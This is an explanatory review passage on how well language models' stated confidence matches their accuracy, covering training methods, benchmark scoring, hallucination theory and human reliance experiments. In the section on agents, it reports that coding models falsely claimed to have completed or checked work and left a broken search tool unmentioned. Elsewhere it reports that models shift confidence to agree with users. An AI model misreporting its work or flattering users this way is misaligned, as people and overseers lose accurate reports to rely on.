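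In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that a model could learn to state its confidence. They trained GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with statements such as "90%" or "high confidence", and these stayed fairly well calibrated on types of arithmetic that the training hadn't covered. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT and similar models could do this without special training, and that the figures they stated were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. In 2024, however, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models were generally overconfident, with most of their stated figures between 80 and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

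Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among repeated answers. But the models made only nine and eight mistakes, so one or two unusual mistakes could have changed these results noticeably. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning shifted stated confidence for the same answers by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4 to 9% of the answers across a 0.8 threshold. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which answer a 17-year-old had written, and their stated confidence was a better guide to which model was answering than to whether it was right.

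### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks approve of.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of the two stages. For part of a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it plots the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the lettered options against how often those options were right. The base model was highly calibrated, but OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Yet post-training also made the model much better at rejecting common misconceptions.

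The two stages have different objectives, which can explain the damage. Pretraining minimises the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, while much post-training maximises a reward. Suppose a model can give either of two answers, and on questions like this one the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Under the logarithmic score, the model does best to give the first answer a probability of 0.6. Now suppose it earns one point for each right answer instead. If it gives the first answer with probability π, it can expect

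0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

points, which is highest when π is 1. Training on this reward pushes the model to give the first answer every time. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, but anyone who reads its probabilities or repeats the question will find complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests, and the results largely fit this prediction. One comparison covered three versions of a Mistral model: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, which also uses the logarithmic score), and a fine-tuned version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of answers that people preferred over answers they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Size had little effect on the calibration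 of base models' direct answers, even at a billion parameters or fewer. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of their attempts.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to improve the calibration of its post-trained version. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. On trivia questions, this cut the ECE of a small Llama model from 0.173 to 0.031 without any labelled cases. On Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches, the ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.246. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an ECE of 0.177 on the trivia and 0.269 on the searches. Tan and colleagues also found that every kind of post-training they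 examined in the Olmo 2 models made calibration worse, so supervised fine-tuning may do more harm than the Mistral comparison suggests.

Supervised fine-tuning can still undo some of the harm that reinforcement learning does to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training a small Qwen model on the same data. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034, with an AUC of 0.879. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

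Training a model only for calibration can make it less accurate. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that additional training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a DPO-trained model from 0.195 to 0.024. But when the researchers trained only to reduce ECE, the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE close to 0 and only 25% of questions answered correctly.

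Conversation can distort a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user had supplied the same answer. The paper adds that training on human ratings can lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

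### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, in large part on how developers grade their models. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, has a higher expected score than declining to answer. If two models are identical except that one guesses when unsure and the other declines, the one that guesses will get the higher score, and developers who choose models by their scores will prefer it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this kind of grading. The tenth gave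 partial credit for admitting ignorance, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

They propose choosing a confidence level t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. This is the clinic's calculation in reverse, since the tester picks the threshold and works out the cost. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

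Some national exams already penalize wrong answers, as does the AA-Omniscience score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so corresponds to t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise, a model that rarely guesses will do best on tests with heavy penalties, a model that often guesses will do best on tests with light ones, and developers won't agree on which is better. They also want the penalties added to the main tests that developers compete on, because a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh dozens that reward guessing.

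A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and declines otherwise. Testers can check this by varying the threshold and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability. The evidence so far is not encouraging. The small open models tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* barely changed their behaviour when the threshold changed.

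One objection is that better grading gives a model a reason to decline but doesn't help it judge when to do so. System A, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, would answer every question at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.75. Even Arora and colleagues' most cautious model, whose reward favoured declining, answered too often. Kalai and colleagues point out that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since some errors are worse than others and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Their argument rests on mathematics and a survey of tests, so it shows that current grading rewards guessing but doesn't measure how much hallucination the grading causes.

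### Why a calibrated base model produces falsehoods

Grading can't be the only cause of hallucination, because base models hallucinate before anyone has graded them. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some hallucination follows from predicting text well.

Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't contain that birthday, so about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind should also be ones the model has never seen. (Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.) A model that imitates the text accurately must therefore state birthdays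 it hasn't seen about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

With a probability of at least 99%, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. One term shrinks as the training text grows, and the other shrinks as the ratio of false possibilities to true ones grows. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. It is also weak for titles of books and articles, which tend to appear many times. Invented references therefore need another explanation, such as a model too small to store every real title.

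In this theorem, a model is calibrated if it generates each kind of statement about as often as such statements occur in real text. A model could be calibrated in this report's sense, with stated confidences that match its accuracy, and never assert an unknown birthday. It could say that it doesn't know, or give a date and say that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The paper's title is therefore easy to misread. Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that hallucination is not inevitable and that post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated in the theorem's sense.

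Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can decline. They imagine giving a model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and using its own probabilities to sort one from the other. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (a term for the number of valid answers) − (miscalibration).

If a model sorts true birthdays from false ones no better than chance, its sorting error is about one half, and nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong. The miscalibration term is typically small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would have improved its training score. But a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text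 very poorly.

*Innovation* (2026) examines when the original theorem gives an informative bound. In one version of the theorem, the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. A further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are removes this dependence. *Innovation* also derives new lower bounds that complement the original ones. The criticism matters more for questions with only a few possible answers than for birthdays, where false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

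### Rewarding an accurate number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward instead of the test. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward and the second subtracts the Brier score.

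A model could conceivably exploit this by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which makes the Brier penalty zero. To see why that doesn't pay, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as for the weather forecaster, so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

Whatever answer it gives, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 0.6 probability of being right and another has 0.3, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.20, and giving a deliberately wrong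 answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

The logarithmic score would not work here in place of the Brier score, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the method avoids this problem with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are suitably bounded.

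They trained a base model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, as expected from a model that states 100% confidence every time. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.69. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the roughly 0.24 it would have scored by stating 62% for every answer, so the model learned its average accuracy much better than it learned which answers were wrong.

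On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the ordinary one and 0.40 for the base model. The new training therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but the model was still far less well calibrated on them than on the original questions. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model only to judge the first model's answers. It did nearly as well on the original questions, with an ECE of 0.07, and slightly worse on the others, at 0.24, but this method required running two large models.

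Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a single confidence figure has to do two jobs. Before a model starts reasoning, it can estimate only how often it solves problems like this one. Afterwards it can judge the particular answer. They train a model to state both figures. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first figure is 0.75 in every attempt, and the target for the second is 1 in the six successes and 0 in the two failures. They compared several methods under the same conditions, using simplified versions of some. These are three of the results for their model with seven billion parameters, which had trained only on mathematics:

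| Training reward | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUC | Maths: ECE | TriviaQA: ECE | SimpleQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.789 | 0.502 | 0.211 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| With a Brier term (Damani and colleagues) | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| Two confidence figures (CALIBER) | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

The mathematics results may make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which stage of each training run to report. On SimpleQA, the model answered only 5% of the questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.296 means that it was still far too confident. When the researchers swapped the two targets, calibration got worse on every set of unfamiliar questions, which supports their argument, though on mathematics the smaller model did about as well either way. One rival method in a 30-billion-parameter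 model reached an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, but its AUC was 0.508, which means that its confidence, like System A's, barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why scoring-rule training so often teaches a model to match its average accuracy and little else. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. The pressure to use a figure more often is proportional to how often the model already uses it, so a model that outputs 0.3 once in a thousand attempts hardly learns when 0.3 would be right. When they trained a Qwen model with Damani and colleagues' reward, its ECE fell but its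 AUC didn't improve. Its success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6 across all the responses. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that the model trains on low figures as often as high ones. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but learns its reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat the mistakes.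 This step improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

### Knowing the answer and knowing one's own mind

A model that learns to predict its own success could be learning to recognise which questions it tends to get right, or to detect how strongly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two.

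Researchers trained ten small open models to estimate their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it, meaning the probability that they would choose the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, the researchers also calculated the model's consistency, which is 1 if all its probability is on one option and 0 if the probability is spread evenly. Consistency and accuracy are both close to 1 when a model puts nearly all its probability on the right option, but accuracy is close to 0 when that option is wrong, even though consistency is still close to 1.

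Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they hadn't trained on. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the first figure comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe on their hidden states. When one trained Qwen model was tested on unfamiliar medical topics, its estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many questions, the model chose the same wrong option nearly every time, but it never estimated its chance of success below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options.

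Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence estimates correlating at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical test questions came from different specialities than the training ones. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the estimates again followed consistency. Across all the test sets, estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on distant ones. The correlation with consistency also appeared earlier in training.

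These results suggest that calibration training gives a model a general sense of how settled its answer is and a record of how well it has done on familiar kinds of question. Only the general sense carries over to new subjects, and it can't detect errors that the model makes firmly. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, which also appeared in Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, where repeated sampling unanimously supported six of the 17 mistakes. Yax and colleagues doubt that any training could remove this limitation completely, because a model may hold a false belief exactly as firmly as a true one. Their evidence comes from small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Models that can check their work or look things up have an additional source of doubt.

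### Whether "probably" means probably

Chatbots rarely give percentages unless someone asks. Kalai and colleagues point out that a chatbot would sound strange saying it was "1/365 certain" of a birthday. In ordinary conversation, a model conveys confidence by using or omitting words such as "probably" and "I think". Its wording is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, even if it doesn't match the model's accuracy.

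Suppose a model gives the same answer in 95 of 100 attempts, and such answers are right 60% of the time. Describing the answer as "almost certainly" right would be faithful to the model's internal confidence but would mislead the user. "Probably" would serve the user better, though it would not be faithful to that confidence. The same wording can be faithful and also inform the user accurately only if the internal confidence is calibrated. Judging wording on either count also requires deciding what probability each word stands for, and readers disagree about that.

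Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested fidelity in 2024 by comparing how decisive a model's answer sounded with how often its other answers to the same question agreed with it. The leading models of the time mostly answered decisively even when their other answers contradicted the first. When instructions encouraged hedging, the models didn't reliably hedge the answers that varied. However, agreement between answers is only one measure of internal confidence. In a small test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement did, so a mismatch between the two doesn't always mean the stated confidence is wrong.

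Scoring-rule training doesn't directly reward fidelity, because the score depends on the stated confidence and the outcome, not on the model's internal state. But if Yax and colleagues are right, it may produce something close to fidelity on unfamiliar subjects, where trained estimates follow the model's own consistency more closely than they follow the truth.

### What developers ask of their models

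Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be open about its own confidence. Being calibrated means that Claude's confidence matches the facts, while being open means that its words match its confidence. A sincerely overconfident model would therefore be open but not calibrated.

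OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and reorganised in October 2026. The 2024 version ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' reward produces the same order if declining to answer scores 0. A right answer scores 1 at full confidence and 0.84 at a confidence of 0.6, while a wrong answer scores −0.36 at a confidence of 0.6 and −1 at full confidence.

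The ranking doesn't specify when a model should decline to answer, and the reward gives a model no reason to, which OpenAI may not have intended. An honest answer has an expected reward of p², which is never below 0, so a model trained on this reward would always offer its best guess, with a low confidence figure if necessary. Under Kalai and colleagues' penalty, the same model would decline whenever p was below t. A guess labelled "5% likely" may help a doctor who is listing possible diagnoses, but it could harm a patient who remembers the diagnosis and forgets the figure.

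## How well calibrated current language models are

Language models tend to be overconfident on questions they often get wrong and underconfident on questions they nearly always get right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, and list their departures from it.

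The models answered questions from six sets and gave the probability that each answer was right. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied widely between sets, as these averages over the 11 models show:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
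| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% |

For HaluEval, the researchers supplied an answer to each question, and the model gave only the probability that the answer was right. About half of the answers were false. The accuracy figure is the share of these answers that were true, so it is the same for every model.

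The overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Weighting the six sets by size gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, both lower than the published averages, but the gap is still nine points. On a test of only SciQ and SAT-EN questions, the same models would have looked underconfident.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Four models solved at least 95% of the LSAT-AR puzzles, which come from the American law school admission test. The other seven solved 29% to 45%, with average confidences of 64% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B solved 34% and averaged 89% confidence, while o3 solved 97% and averaged only 82%. These figures cover 86 of the 230 puzzles because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply.

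### Predicting when people will die

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, since logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. The prompt might describe an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at which he will die and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder.

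Nobody has to wait for the man to die, because US government life tables give the true probability that a guess is right. For each age in the range, the researchers multiply the chance of reaching that age by the chance that someone who reaches it dies before the next birthday, then add the results. Suppose a model guesses 80, give or take a year. If the man has a 60% chance of reaching 79, and the chances of dying at 79, 80 and 81 are 5%, 5.5% and 6%, the probability is

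0.60 × 0.05 + 0.57 × 0.055 + 0.539 × 0.06 = 0.094,

so a calibrated model would state about 9%. Ordinary tests compare confidence with answers that are simply right or wrong, so chance affects the result. LifeEval avoids this by comparing confidence with a known probability.

On the hardest questions, with a range of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

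The five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their guesses were only slightly better, with an average 54.2% chance of being right against 52.8% for the chat models. The best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance. The two groups differed mainly in how closely their confidence followed the true probability, with a correlation of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost one percentage point with each extra point of difficulty.

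Some models seem to have memorised the life tables. A language model used to check the written reasoning classified over 70% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, as clearly using specific values from the tables. It classified almost no replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7 this way, yet that reasoning model still had an ECE of 0.040. Memorisation therefore can't account for the reasoning models' whole advantage over the chat models. But all the reasoning models dated from 2025 and most of the chat models from 2024, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning caused the difference.

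### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation based on regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy sign of accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy when questions get harder and rises less when they get easier.

System A, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, is the extreme case. Suppose it gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 25 of 50 hard ones. It is then underconfident by 20 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones, but its ECE over all 100 is 0. So a system that can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones can be perfectly calibrated overall and still have a strong hard-easy effect.

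Most of these models were overconfident on average across LifeEval's range of difficulties, which noise alone wouldn't cause. Michael and colleagues suggest that a model can't allow for missing relevant facts if it doesn't detect that they are missing. They add that training on human ratings may increase overconfidence if people prefer answers that sound sure.

### Results for the newest models

Newer models make fewer factual errors, but they aren't necessarily better calibrated. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder version that Artificial Analysis now uses.

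Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Claude Fable 5.2, also owed its high score more to knowledge than to restraint. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about its release, it ranked first for right answers but 15th for avoiding wrong ones. On an earlier leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and scored 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 with fewer right answers, so it must have given fewer wrong ones.

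These figures don't include any confidences. About 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's definite answers are right. Its score would be the same whether it presented them all as certain, which would be overconfident, or gave each a confidence of 0.87, which would be well calibrated on average.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports error rates rather than calibration. OpenAI reran conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual mistake and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported mistake. The improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning. Because these conversations had already produced errors, the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

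Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes calibration in its definition of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. It reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. However, a model could fit that description of calibration by declining to answer often enough, without its confidence matching its accuracy at every level.

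### New wording and persistent users

A model that is well calibrated on one test may not be in ordinary use, where people phrase their requests differently and argue with the answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) examined how wording affects ten ways of estimating confidence across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They kept each question fixed and varied the instruction in ten ways, for example by replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question".

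When the answer kept its meaning, confidence usually changed little. The standard deviation of stated confidence across the ten instructions was only 0.01 to 0.02 on two of the question sets. Meyer and colleagues had found larger shifts when they reworded the request for the confidence itself, so the wording of that request may have more effect. Xia and colleagues didn't reword the questions and tested only English, so their results don't show how stable confidence is when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

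Stated confidence can be stable but inaccurate. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.15 on SciQ but 0.61 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Stated confidence also hardly changed when a model gave a different answer to the same question, which suggests that it depended more on the question than on the answer.

Calibration can get worse when a user argues. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then sent messages designed to change its answers. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. After the second turn, expected calibration error had risen by 10 to 20 percentage points on the three question sets. The model changed right answers to wrong ones much more often than the reverse, and its confidence didn't fall to match.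 Among the conversations in which confidence rose, 23.7% on average went from a right answer to a wrong one.

The calibration of stated confidence also got worse, with ECE on trivia questions rising from 0.22 to 0.42. ECE rose less for Google's Gemma 2 9B, from 0.26 to 0.31. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the models' hidden states at each turn, which reduced Llama's second-turn ECE on trivia to 0.02. This method requires labelled conversations. The models tested were small ones from 2024, so larger current models may be harder to talk out of a right answer.

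### Knowledge that changes

A method for estimating confidence can also become outdated when developers train a model further. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using copies of open models saved at different stages of training, called checkpoints. The checkpoints came from two Olmo 3 models and Marin 8B.

In one test, confidences from an early checkpoint were applied unchanged to later checkpoints' answers to the same trivia questions. They still distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.83 to 0.85. Later checkpoints tend to know the same common facts and miss the same obscure ones, so a method can score well without detecting anything the model has learned since the early checkpoint.

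Wang and colleagues then looked only at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. The old confidences had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these questions, because each question had the same confidence at both checkpoints. A method that measures how much probability a model gives to answers with the same meaning did better. For Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, its AUC was 0.886 on the full set. On the questions where the checkpoints differed, its AUC was 0.760, but assuming that the later checkpoint was always right gave 0.735. When the researchers gave equal weight to facts gained and facts lost, the method favoured the right checkpoint about two-thirds of the time, so it detected some changes in knowledge.

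Facts that change after training pose a different problem. A model trained before an election may name the previous president with as much confidence as it did when that answer was right. Repeated sampling and probes can't detect the change, because the model itself hasn't changed. The model could still lower its confidence by accounting for how long ago its training ended and how often such facts change, or it could look the answer up.

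### Agents that report success

Small errors in confidence can become large ones over a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and fails if any step fails. If each step has a 90% chance of success but the agent assumes 95%, it will estimate a 60% chance of completing the task when the real chance is 35%. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the errors don't always compound this way. Still, the coding agent that Kaddour and colleagues tested estimated about twice its real chance of success.

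An agent may also simply report that the work is done, which a user will probably take as near certainty. OpenAI tested how often its models made misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, including false claims to have completed or checked something. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. In a simpler test, a task normally required a search, but the search tool didn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

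These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonest reports. A user deciding how far to believe an agent's report of success would need to know how often such reports are true in ordinary work.

### A calibration column

Developers could measure calibration on many of the tests they already use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* proposes that researchers report a calibration score beside every main result, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Testers mark each answer right or wrong on most tests of mathematics, coding and short factual answers, and they can ask the model for its confidence. Calibration is harder to measure on long replies because many answers may be acceptable.

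The paper found no calibration results in any of nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It points out that miscalibration also affects research, since many researchers use one language model to grade another or to select training data. An overconfident grader could distort the comparison between two models without anyone noticing.

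A single calibration score would be an improvement, but it could easily mislead. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and gave every answer a confidence equal to the chance of getting that question right. This method ignores the answers, yet it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83. A clinic could use such a method to decide which questions to send to a doctor, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. But it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

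Their results for real methods support the criticism better. On SciQ, the method with the lowest ECE, 0.02, used a score computed from the models' attention patterns. Its AUC was only 0.55, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Someone choosing by ECE alone would still have picked it over a probe trained on hidden states, which had an ECE of 0.15 but an AUC of 0.75.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* describes AUC as less useful than calibration for systems in use. But, as with Systems A and C, poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Platt scaling could probably remove much of the probe's calibration error, but it couldn't raise the attention score's AUC. A results table with AUC and ECE, each given separately for easy and hard questions, would show this difference and the hard-easy effect.

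## What people do when shown confidence or explanations

Accurate confidence figures improve a decision only if people respond to them sensibly. In a typical experiment on this, people answer a question, see a program's answer with or without extra information such as a confidence figure or an explanation, and then give a final answer. Researchers can check whether people rely on the program more when its answers are more likely to be right, and whether their final answers improve.

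### Better-placed reliance, no better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice rounds, they made 40 predictions, gaining five cents for each right answer and losing two for each wrong one. Each time, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

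Without the confidence score, participants used the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, they used the answer much more often when confidence was above 80%. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model before seeing its answer. The display had improved trust calibration, a goal that Zhang and colleagues call "distinct from enhancing trust". Advertising a model's high overall accuracy, for example, may lead people to accept more of its answers without helping them tell which ones are correct.

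But the final answers were no more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. So participants who rejected its least confident answers on average replaced them with less accurate ones. High confidence didn't help much either, because people seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high.

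Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing a model's confidence improves decisions only when the person knows something the model doesn't. They tried to create that situation by hiding marital status from one version of the model, but this lowered its accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so participants gained little advantage over it. The main comparison was between two groups of 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

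*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes a study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Seeing its overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but seeing its record on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The overall figure was the same for every answer, like System A's constant 0.7. The participants who decided better didn't report understanding the system better, which suggests that people can learn when to rely on a system without learning how it works.

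### What people take from a chatbot's wording

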